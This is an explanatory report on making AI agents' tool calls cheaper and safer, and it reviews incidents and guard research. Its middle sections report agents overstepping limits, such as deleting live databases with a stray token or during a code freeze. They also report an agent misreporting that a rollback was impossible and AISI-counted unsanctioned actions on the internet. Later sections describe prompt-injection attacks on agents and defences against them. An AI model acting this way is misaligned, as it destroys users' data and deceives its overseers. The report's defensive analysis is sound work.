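Rewriting the text that the model reads can prevent some needless calls without adding a decision at each step. Wu, Meij and Yilmaz (2025), in *A Joint Optimization Framework for Enhancing Efficiency of Tool Utilization*, refine the agent's instructions and the tools' descriptions together. The two texts affect each other. For example, an instruction to check stock before ordering helps little if the descriptions of two similar tools don't make clear which one checks stock. Wu, Meij and Yilmaz conclude that improving this text is critical to making agents faster and cheaper.

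*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) found that optimising instructions and tool descriptions together worked better than optimising either alone. It measures whether the agent picks the right tool and fills in the right arguments, but these measures don't show whether the agent makes fewer calls.

The tools may also need to change. AWS's *Agent tool serving cost optimization* warns that a tool that returns too little information forces the agent to make follow-up calls. If the supplier's tool accepted a list of parts, the shop's agent could get all 30 prices with one request.

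### Saving model calls instead of tool calls

A cache can avoid running a tool, but the model still has to write the request and read the result. Two other methods mainly reduce how often the agent has to run the model between tool calls.

*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) bundles common sequences of calls into single tools, called meta-tools. The method combines records of past runs into a graph that shows how many runs took each step. Someone who knows the tools writes rules for merging equivalent paths, so that two runs that read the same files in a different order count as the same. The software then builds a chain from the most common step, extending it while more than half of the runs continue the same way. Each chain becomes a new tool, and the agent keeps the original tools too.

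They tested this on the 168 tasks of one part of AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Gmail. Each of the five meta-tools for AppWorld fetches the user's password and logs in to a different app. The table shows totals without and with the meta-tools. API calls outnumber model calls because the model writes code that can make several API calls in one turn.

| Model | Model calls | API calls | Tasks solved |
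|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3,665 → 3,229 | 9,115 → 6,415 | 69.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,801 → 2,588 | 5,010 → 4,869 | 89.3% → 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,137 → 2,226 | 6,253 → 8,821 | 14.3% → 16.1% |

GPT-5.1 used a meta-tool on 98.2% of the tasks and took, on average, 2.63 fewer steps on each. Its database operations fell only from 26.2 to 25.7 per task, so it did much the same work in fewer rounds. GPT-OSS made 41% more API calls with the meta-tools than without them. Abuzakuk and colleagues observed that it often failed to take its earlier actions into account and called a meta-tool again.

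GPT-5.1 solved six more tasks with the meta-tools, and Claude solved six fewer. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute the drop to chance on tasks where Claude used no meta-tool, but there were only three such tasks. Chance may still explain the drop, but it could then explain GPT-5.1's gain too.

The savings were less certain on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on simulated websites, where runs have less in common. GPT-5.1 used a meta-tool on 30.6% of the tasks and saved an average of one step on each. That accounts for only about 280 of the 527 model calls it saved, and the rest came from tasks where it used no meta-tool.

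Bundling calls also hides the intermediate results from the model. In one of the paper's examples, a meta-tool finds an employee and fetches a document about them. If the search returns the wrong Alice, the tool fetches the wrong person's passport before the model can detect the error.

AutoTool lets software, rather than the model, choose some of the calls. In 322 recorded runs of simulated science experiments, Jia and Li found that agents that had just moved to a new place looked around next 88.7% of the time. AutoTool counts such patterns as the agent works. Before each step, it scores the likely next tools by how often they have followed the recent ones and how well their descriptions fit the agent's current intention. If the best score is high enough, AutoTool tries to fill in that tool's arguments from earlier results and the current state. If it can fill in all of them, it runs the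 tool without calling the model. If any are missing, the model chooses the next call as usual.

Jia and Li added AutoTool to ReAct and to Reflexion, a version of ReAct that reviews its own errors, and ran both with Llama 4 Scout. Each cell in the table gives the average number of model calls, then a progress score from 0 to 1 for how many of a task's intermediate goals the agent reached.

| Test | ReAct | ReAct with AutoTool | Reflexion | Reflexion with AutoTool |
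|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 24.1 / 0.394 | 20.4 / 0.531 | 30.7 / 0.481 | 23.7 / 0.453 |
| Science experiments | 23.3 / 0.716 | 17.8 / 0.708 | 24.9 / 0.730 | 19.5 / 0.712 |
| Academic database | 7.58 / 0.901 | 6.32 / 0.895 | 8.85 / 0.917 | 7.05 / 0.923 |

Model calls fell by 15% to 25%, and progress fell slightly in four of the six comparisons. ReAct with AutoTool made the large gain on household tasks, but it was also the only agent to which Jia and Li added a recovery step. This step gives the agent a list of available actions after repeated failures. Reflexion with AutoTool lacked this step, and its progress on household tasks fell.

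AutoTool lets software make some of the agent's decisions, but it does not seem to reduce tool calls. In a separate test on the science experiments, the agent using AutoTool took about 24 actions per task with 17 model calls, while plain ReAct made about 23 model calls, normally with one action each.

Jia and Li limited AutoTool's predicted calls to 30% of all actions and never allowed two in a row. On household tasks, predicted calls reached that limit, at 1,076 of 3,605 actions, so the limit largely determined the saving. It also restricts the harm from bad predictions, which in these tests was at most a wasted move or a pointless query. With tools that can delete files, a single bad prediction could do lasting damage. If an agent usually deletes the original after copying a file, AutoTool might predict the deletion even when the copy is incomplete. AutoTool lowers the score of a sequence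 that fails, but only after the call has run.

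## Destructive calls in real use, and limits on what a call can do

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took a single call, so no cache, repeat detector or spending cap would have stopped it. The outcome depended on what the agent's credentials allowed and whether anyone could reverse the deletion.

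### One request to Railway

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two writers agree on the main events but disagree about some of Railway's safeguards.

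On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It came across login credentials that did not match, then found an access token (a digital key) in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway's API a volumeDelete request with the ID of the volume, or virtual disk, that held the live database. Railway's software carried out the request immediately. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

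Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. He writes that nothing warned him of this, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's process made the broadest kind of token the easiest to create. The API did not ask for confirmation. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have taken effect after 48 hours, and a user could have cancelled it before then.

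The call also made the volume's backups unavailable, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, as people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars. On 27 April, after the disruption to PocketOS's customers, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*). Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but doesn't say which copy it restored.

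### A deletion during a code freeze

A similar incident, this time without a stray token, occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where an agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. His project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

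Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, 11 times according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* (2026), a Japanese overview of agent incidents. The freeze seems to have been only a written instruction to the model, because the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. In a statement quoted by NDTV, he called this unacceptable, offered a refund, and said Replit had started to separate customers' development and production databases automatically.

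The agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. The Stack quotes Replit's description of its rollback feature, which covers database changes as well as code edits. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that the platform could still restore.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

Both agents gave explanations when their users confronted them. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", as SFist (2025) reported from Lemkin's screenshots. That explanation is hard to reconcile with @IT's account of the same deletion, in which the agent judged that re-creating the database tables was the cleanest fix.

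Neither explanation is evidence of the cause. A model writes its explanation after the event, from the text of the session and the user's question, and the explanation can be plausible even if it doesn't describe the process that produced the call. The useful parts of the reply that Crane calls a confession are those that other records can confirm. For example, the reply quoted a rule against destructive commands, which Crane says matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. The model therefore probably had the rule in its context, but that doesn't explain why it made the call.

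The rule's wording also left a gap. It prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, unless the user asked for them, but the agent had sent a web request to a cloud provider. A person would probably understand that the rule's purpose covered both, and the agent made the same connection in its reply afterwards, but software enforcing the rule literally would have allowed the request.

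### Limits on access

Crane complains that Railway's tokens all have full power. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. The first three cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and the user can narrow project access to a single environment. The fourth gives outside apps specific permissions that the user grants. The first three restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But if Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, his token had to work there too, and only a limit on operations would have let it add a domain but not delete the disk.

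Railway also offers a connection through the Model Context Protocol. The user logs in with a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the connection leaves no long-lived token on the computer. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. A safer connection also doesn't help much if an old account-wide token is still in a file the agent can read.

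Separating test and live systems also limits damage, but only if nothing connects them. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the account-wide token worked outside it. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes a similar failure in a file system, based on a developer's Reddit post. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of his project. The copy contained 614 folders that were links to his live files. When the agent emptied the copy, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which only about 7,300 belonged to the test copy.

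A dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing it, might have caught this. It could have listed 55,550 files where the developer expected about 7,300, as long as it followed the links as the real command did and someone compared the numbers. At PocketOS, a dry run that returned only the volume's ID would have been little help. It would have had to show that the volume held a live database.

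Railway already had a similar feature, staged changes, which collects edits for a user to review before they take effect. The agent bypassed it by calling the API directly.

### Delays, confirmation and backups

Railway has since changed its API so that a deletion request marks the volume for removal and the data remains for another 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays removing backups.

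This would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to reverse, because Crane noticed it within minutes. A company that lost a volume on Friday evening and noticed on Monday morning would miss the 48-hour window. Restoration can also fail. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user's post on Railway's support site, describes a deleted volume that stayed scheduled for deletion after the user reattached it, and whose files remained inaccessible. The delay also applies only to deleting a volume, so it wouldn't help if an agent emptied the tables of a database.

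Crane argues that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that standard, because an agent can type the name. A code sent to the owner's phone would meet it if the agent has no access to the phone.

Railway's documentation describes a stricter rule for one command that deletes files from a volume. The command won't run when an AI agent invokes it, so a person has to run it. However, the agent at PocketOS called Railway's API directly instead of using its command-line program, and a check in that program can't stop such a request. Confirmation also works only if people read what they approve.

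If all these limits fail, recovery depends on a copy that the agent can't reach. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Claude, while updating page numbers, deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

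Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the makers of a Swedish television series lost months of editing because their backup system had failed, and had to start again from the raw footage. Press sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor".

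### GoEX: letting the call run first

A person asked to confirm a call must judge what it will do before it runs. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that it is often easier to judge the result. For example, a person can check whether a folder has been sorted correctly without the programming skill needed to check the code that sorts it. They accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

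GoEX is a runtime, the software that executes the calls a model writes. After a call runs, the user looks at the outcome and either keeps it or reverses it, which the researchers call "post-facto validation". This is risky if the call can't be reversed, so GoEX combines an undo function with what they call damage confinement, which restricts in advance what a call can affect.

Suppose a user asks an agent to post a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. GoEX keeps the user's credentials on the user's own device and retrieves only the one for Slack. The model writes the call, and GoEX runs it in a container, a closed-off environment with only the files and access the call needs. If the user sees the message in the channel and decides it is wrong, GoEX looks for a matching reverse call in a table called the reversion set. If it finds none, the model writes one. GoEX records whether the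 reversal worked so it can use the result next time.

The table sometimes has to match the call's arguments as well as its name. For instance, a command for deleting Slack messages might take the number of messages to delete, and the wrong number would also delete other people's messages.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a reverse call written by the model is not guaranteed to work. Their principle is to let the model get each reverse call wrong at most once. That may be acceptable for a chat message, but a single failed reversal could lose a database. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know to be reversible. Even then, deleting a Slack message restores only the channel, and a colleague may already have read the message.

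### An email that nobody can recall

GoEX has no call that reverses a sent email, so it has to rely on confinement. For example, the user could allow the agent to read email but not send it. GoEX also searches the user's request for the name of a service and provides only the credentials for that service. A request to send a Slack message therefore gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank.

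This prevents some serious accidents, but not the one Patil and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which a user asks an assistant to email their boss and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The task requires access to email, and an agent with that access can write to anyone. To prevent the mistake without blocking the task, a rule would have to check the recipient's address. Other researchers have tested written rules of this kind against prompt injection.

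Matching names is also a crude way to interpret a request. If a user wrote "don't touch my bank account", a simple search for "bank" would match and might provide the credential the user wanted to withhold.

A delay could make some emails reversible. If the software held each message for ten minutes before sending it, the user could cancel it during that time, much as Railway's customers can now cancel a deletion.

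### Undo for databases and files

GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. In the first, the model writes an operation that reverses the original. If the agent raised every price by 10, the reverse operation lowers every price by 10. The second way uses a transaction, a standard database feature that holds a change open until the user either commits it, which makes it permanent, or rolls it back. A rollback reliably restores the earlier state, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open.

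Reverse operations work poorly for deletions. GoEX gives the model the original operation and the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, but it can leave out the database's contents to protect sensitive data. Without them, the model could re-create a deleted table but not the customer records that were in it.

GoEX first tests each operation and its reversal in a container, but copying a large database takes a lot of resources, so the model makes up a small one for the test. Because the model has access to the made-up records, the reversal could pass the test and still fail on the real database. Saving a copy of the records before deleting them would solve this, and Patil and colleagues suggest doing the same for deleted emails.

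For files, the model can also write a reverse command, which GoEX tests on a copy of the folder. Restoring an earlier version with Git is more reliable. GoEX limits the agent to a folder that Git tracks, because Git can't restore anything outside it.

The deletion that Infobae reported shows a weakness in relying on Git alone. The agent also damaged the store where Git keeps the contents of old versions, so the developer could still see the names of thousands of files but could not recover much of what was in them. A version history that the agent can delete is not an independent backup, and GoEX would have the same problem if a command could reach Git's own files.

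GoEX's design also lets users require that a group of actions either all succeed or have no lasting effect. For the online shop whose agent reached its spending cap after changing 18 of 30 prices, the software would restore the 18 old prices. This only works if every step in the group is reversible.

Neither a transaction nor Git would have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted the disk that held the database. GoEX's approach to credentials might have helped, because an agent confined to a container with only the files for its task could not have found a token in an unrelated file. Patil and colleagues also want more services to offer dry runs, as AWS does for some calls, so that users can approve a preview when a call can't be reversed. They present a design and working software, but don't measure how many damaging calls GoEX prevents or how often its reversals succeed.

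### How often agents cause damage

Incident reports show that agents can destroy live data, but not how often they do so per call. Calculating that rate would require the number of damaging calls and the total number of calls made by comparable agents. The reports cover only some of the damaging calls and don't include the total.

The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports, and the Replit deletion as incident 1152, with five. The number of reports reflects press coverage. The database probably omits losses that nobody noticed, that a backup quickly repaired or that a company kept private. Ten public deletions in a year would be one per million calls if agents had made ten million calls, and one per billion if they had made ten billion. A rate per call would also count very different losses equally, since one command can delete a single file or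 tens of thousands.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations on the live internet. The table shows their distribution, with shares calculated from AISI's counts.

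| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that it had left online. The actions were therefore not independent, so the difference between the two models is less certain than it appears from the percentages. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope.

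AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs, but no evidence that they caused real-world harm. It warns that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The figures also don't give a rate per call, because AISI counted by run and each run took many steps.

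## Checking each call before it runs

A gate that checks each call before it runs can stop an agent's email to the wrong person and let its other emails through. Access limits and undo functions are little help with such a mistake. Researchers have built gates from written rules and from guard models, or guards, which are language models trained to judge calls.

### What a guard has to go on

A guard receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the calls and results so far, and the agent's proposed call. It needs all of these because the same call can be right for one request and wrong for another. Emailing ten invoices to an outside address is fine if the user asked for it. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, and the address comes from a message the agent just read, the call is probably the result of a prompt injection.

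Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolSafe* that many earlier guards for agents judged a complete plan or a finished trajectory. A plan can't include what the agent will read while carrying it out. A verdict on a finished trajectory can take everything into account and help an investigator, but it comes too late to prevent a call. Judging one call at a time also has a weakness, because the guard doesn't know what the agent will do next, and each step of a harmful sequence may look harmless.

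### Scoring attacks and completed tasks together

To test a gate, researchers need an environment where a bad call can't hurt anyone. An early one was ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. It tests how agents handle instructions that leave out something important, so damage can occur without an attacker. A language model simulates the tools by reading each call and making up a plausible result, and a language model also scores the agent's behaviour.

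Simulating tools with a model makes new tests easy to write. However, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AgentDojo* that it is a poor way to study prompt injection, because planted instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead the model that simulates the tools or the one that scores the result.

Their benchmark, AgentDojo, uses ordinary code for both jobs. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings, which are an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals make 144 test cases, and the four settings together have 629. After each run, the code checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, the agent paid the user's bill and whether it sent money to the attacker.

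AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two measures of *utility*, or completed work. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.

In the original tests, agents with more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. A low attack success rate can therefore be due simply to an agent's incompetence, and the utility figures help rule out that explanation.

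### Three judgements on each call

Mou and colleagues' guard, TS-Guard, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. For each proposed call, it writes a short analysis and then answers three questions:

- Is the user's request harmful?
- Is the call linked to an attack by a third party?
- Is the call safe, possibly unsafe or clearly unsafe?

Mou and colleagues trained it with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt starts with a reward of 1 and loses 1/3 for each wrong answer. Training on all three questions produced fewer false positives than training on the safety rating alone.

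The question about third parties matters because an agent can read a malicious email and still do what its user asked. A guard that reacts to the email alone will stop harmless calls. GPT-4o made this mistake as a guard on 1,220 calls from AgentDojo runs. It flagged all 352 unsafe calls, but its accuracy of 55.74% implies it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. TS-Guard caught 315 of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged about 64 (7%) of the safe ones.

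In these counts, a rating of "possibly unsafe" is enough to stop a call. If only "clearly unsafe" calls are stopped, TS-Guard catches 52.84% of the unsafe calls instead of 89.49%. An operator who let "possibly unsafe" calls run in order to interrupt users less would lose much of the protection.

### Feedback instead of a full stop

If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 7% per call would give a task with five safe calls about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard system, ends the task at the first alarm. TS-Flow, the second part of ToolSafe, instead sends TS-Guard's analysis back to the agent before the call runs, so the agent can propose something else.

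The table compares the two designs on AgentDojo and ASB (Agent Security Bench), which places attacks either in the user's request or in tool results. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of user tasks completed under attack, both as percentages.

| Agent and test | No guard | TS-Guard ends the task | TS-Guard returns feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16 / 26.87 | 0.95 / 20.79 | 1.16 / 42.78 |
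| GPT-4o, ASB, attack in request | 82.25 / 12.50 | 5.50 / 2.75 | 6.76 / 18.87 |
| GPT-4o, ASB, attack in tool result | 80.00 / 48.00 | 5.50 / 46.63 | 6.19 / 49.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.59 / 42.57 | 1.05 / 36.46 | 1.79 / 42.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB, attack in request | 95.25 / 18.75 | 5.75 / 4.00 | 7.25 / 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB, attack in tool result | 86.50 / 52.25 | 6.50 / 50.00 | 7.00 / 58.12 |

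Returning feedback let through at most 1.5 percentage points more attacks than ending the task, and the agent completed more of the users' tasks in all six tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the LlamaFirewall version also filters incoming text. The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 65% in harmful calls, which matches the average fall in the attack success rate in percentage points. The relative fall is about 93%.

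Agents with feedback also completed more tasks than agents with no guard, by an average of 6.8 points, because an attack can distract an unguarded agent from its user's task. The gain doesn't show how a guard affects performance when there is no attack, since it can then only interfere with the agent's work or have no effect on it.

When Mou and colleagues gave the agent only the guard's safety rating, without its analysis, attacks in ASB's tool results succeeded 26.04% of the time, compared with 7.00% when the agent received both. The guard was the same in both cases, so much of the protection seems to depend on how the agent responds to a warning. The researchers acknowledge that agents don't always take the feedback into account.

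Each check took 1.36 seconds. On AgentDojo, the feedback lengthened the text that the agent had to read by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B. But GPT-4o took 3.79 steps instead of 6.37, and Qwen took 4.76 instead of 5.71. Mou and colleagues attribute this to agents no longer pursuing the attacker's goals. In this case, damage fell along with the number of calls because many of the calls that the agents stopped making were harmful.

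### Safe and unsafe actions in the same situation

A guard can score well in training by learning shortcuts, such as treating every bank transfer as dangerous. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with training data in which the same situation leads to both safe and unsafe actions.

The software first generates a run in which a simulated agent goes wrong at a chosen step. It keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent declines to act and another in which it recognises the risk and continues the task safely. The software also writes a separate, harmless run that uses the same tools.

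Suppose an agent is checking a supplier's invoice that contains a planted instruction to pay a stranger. In the unsafe run, the agent pays. In one safe run, it refuses, and in another, it reports the instruction and finishes checking the invoice. In a fourth, harmless run, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and it does so with the same payment tool. A guard that reacts only to the payment tool or only to the planted instruction will misjudge at least one of the four runs.

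The resulting guard, StepGuard, has four billion parameters. After a first stage of training on 3,000 examples, it judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have stopped nearly a third of harmless actions. For the second stage, the researchers modified GRPO to correct the imbalance. After each batch, the software compares the guard's accuracy on safe and unsafe examples and gives extra weight to whichever is doing worse than intended:

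weight = 1 + 2 × shortfall.

If the aim is equal accuracy on both types of example and the guard is 13 points less accurate on safe ones, each safe example counts about 1.26 times as much as usual. Another factor corrects for having more examples of one type than the other, and the software limits how much these weights can change.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 21.6% and raised the false-negative rate from 11.7% to 13.6%. When the guard supervised a working agent, the agent completed 90.7% of its tasks on AgentDojo instead of 85.3%, and 66.7% instead of 60.0% on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. Attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each.

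### Where the 77.3% reduction comes from

Zheng and colleagues used the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to test several guards on three benchmarks. AgentDyn has longer tasks than AgentDojo, in settings such as shopping and software development, and some of the instructions the agent finds in outside material are helpful. AgentHarm tests how agents respond to requests from malicious users. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the table gives the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed. For AgentHarm, it gives a score for how far the agent carried out harmful requests, then the completion rate for harmless ones.

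| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 / 89.7 | 21.2 / 73.3 | 22.8 / 70.9 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 / 90.7 | 9.3 / 66.7 | 3.4 / 52.8 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 / 92.8 | 13.8 / 70.0 | 5.4 / 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 12.3 / 93.0 | 15.7 / 70.0 | 14.0 / 67.3 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1 / 85.3 | 20.0 / 70.0 | 1.3 / 18.7 |

StepGuard cut mean attack success by 77.3% and lowered mean utility by 2.8 points, according to the paper's abstract. Both figures are averages across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where the results were very different. On AgentDojo, attack success fell by 95%, from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. On AgentDyn, attack success fell by 56%, to 9.3%, and utility dropped by 6.6 points. AgentDyn is harder because the guard must distinguish useful instructions in documents from malicious ones.

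Neither average includes AgentHarm. StepGuard greatly reduced the harm score there, but the agent also completed fewer of the harmless tasks, 52.8% instead of 70.9%, a drop of about a quarter. ShieldAgent-THU, an earlier guard, had the lowest harm score because it left the agent able to do very little.

TS-Guard let more attacks through than StepGuard on both injection benchmarks, but the agent completed more tasks with it. Someone guarding a bank account would probably choose StepGuard and accept the interruptions, whereas TS-Guard might be good enough for a calendar. The test may have put TS-Guard at a disadvantage, because when a guard blocked a call, the agent was asked to reconsider without seeing the guard's reasoning. Sharing that reasoning had made a large difference in Mou and colleagues' experiments.

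StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per check. An average AgentDojo task had 4.22 checks, which added 2.53 seconds, about 7% of the total time. TS-Guard took 0.92 seconds per check on the same equipment.

### Written limits on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that uses ordinary software, not a language model, to check each call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments. The software checks the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. By default, it then returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to continue with the task, but it can instead end the run or ask the user what to do.

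Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's rent of €850 and an electricity bill of €90. A simple rule for the payment tool might be:

`allow send_money when recipient in [landlord, electricity company] and amount <= 900`

In practice, the rule would contain account numbers instead of names. The table shows how it would handle five calls.

| Proposed call | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
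| €850 to the landlord | Allowed | Yes |
| €850 to an account named in a planted instruction | Blocked | Yes |
| €900 to the electricity company | Allowed | No, the bill is €90 |
| €850 to the landlord again | Allowed | No, the rent is already paid |
| €850 to the landlord's new account, given in a genuine email | Blocked | No, the user would want this |

A separate limit for each recipient would fix the third case. The fourth is harder because the rule applies to the arguments of one call and doesn't track earlier payments, so someone would have to change the policy after the first payment. In the last case, no rule about arguments can distinguish a genuine change of account from an attacker's attempt to redirect the rent, because both arrive in the same way. A similar rule for email could stop a message to the wrong person if the policy contained the right address.

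### Who writes the rules

An organisation, a developer or a user can write permanent rules, such as one that forbids all payments abroad. Writing a new policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write an initial policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything an attacker could control. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more.

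An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, then compares the old and new policies. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, someone must approve it. Lowering the payment limit from €900 to €850 would take effect immediately, but adding the landlord's new account would need approval. Only 6% of the policy updates in the AgentDojo tests allowed calls that the old policy had blocked.

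Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that utility stayed about the same. In these tests the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% with the initial policy alone and 0% when a person reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed that this person was alert to security and would reject any unsuitable rule.

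The solver can prove that a policy has not become looser, but not that the original policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and people make mistakes when they write them. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the model that wrote the policy allowed them.

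Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If a user asks for a hotel in Paris, a false review could lead the agent to book a worse hotel using a permitted call. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacker goals of this type from their AgentDojo tests. Progent doesn't check what the agent tells its user either, so it would not catch misleading advice.

All three systems reduced attack success on AgentDojo to between 1% and 2% in their own papers, but these figures can't be used to rank them because the tests used different agents and slightly different tasks. Without any gate, attacks on the same version of GPT-4o succeeded 56.16% of the time in Mou and colleagues' tests and 39.9% of the time in Shi and colleagues' tests. The success rate also depends on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4's was only 6.8% on AgentDojo before Progent reduced it to 0.5%.

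### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed attacks in a benchmark. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but fails against others. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add *adaptive* attacks, which are made with knowledge of the defence. They also suggest trying several attacks on each test case and counting the case as a failure if any works. According to UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page, the US AI Safety Institute later extended the benchmark for an exercise in which it and its British counterpart attacked agents together.

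Even if a check rarely fails, an attacker who keeps trying can have a substantial chance of getting through. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. An attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

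Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, again with every expansion approved, and report that attack success rose only slightly. They wrote fixed texts for two of the attacks and used an automated method for the third, so a persistent human attacker might do better. An attacker's text can't make the enforcement software ignore its rules, so the weak points are the model that writes the policy and the person who approves its changes.

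A guard model is more exposed, because the attacker's text stays in the history it reads when checking each later call. Debenedetti and colleagues' objection to using a language model as a judge also applies to guards. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of StepGuard don't cover adaptive attackers, and Mou and colleagues used the benchmarks' existing attacks.

### Artificial labels and unfamiliar tools

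Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on synthetic runs. They used a single model, GLM-5.1, to plan the runs, act as the agent, simulate many of the tools' replies, label each action and check the quality. In one batch, the checks rejected 69% of the generated groups. But a model may miss its own labelling mistakes when it checks the data, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may remain.

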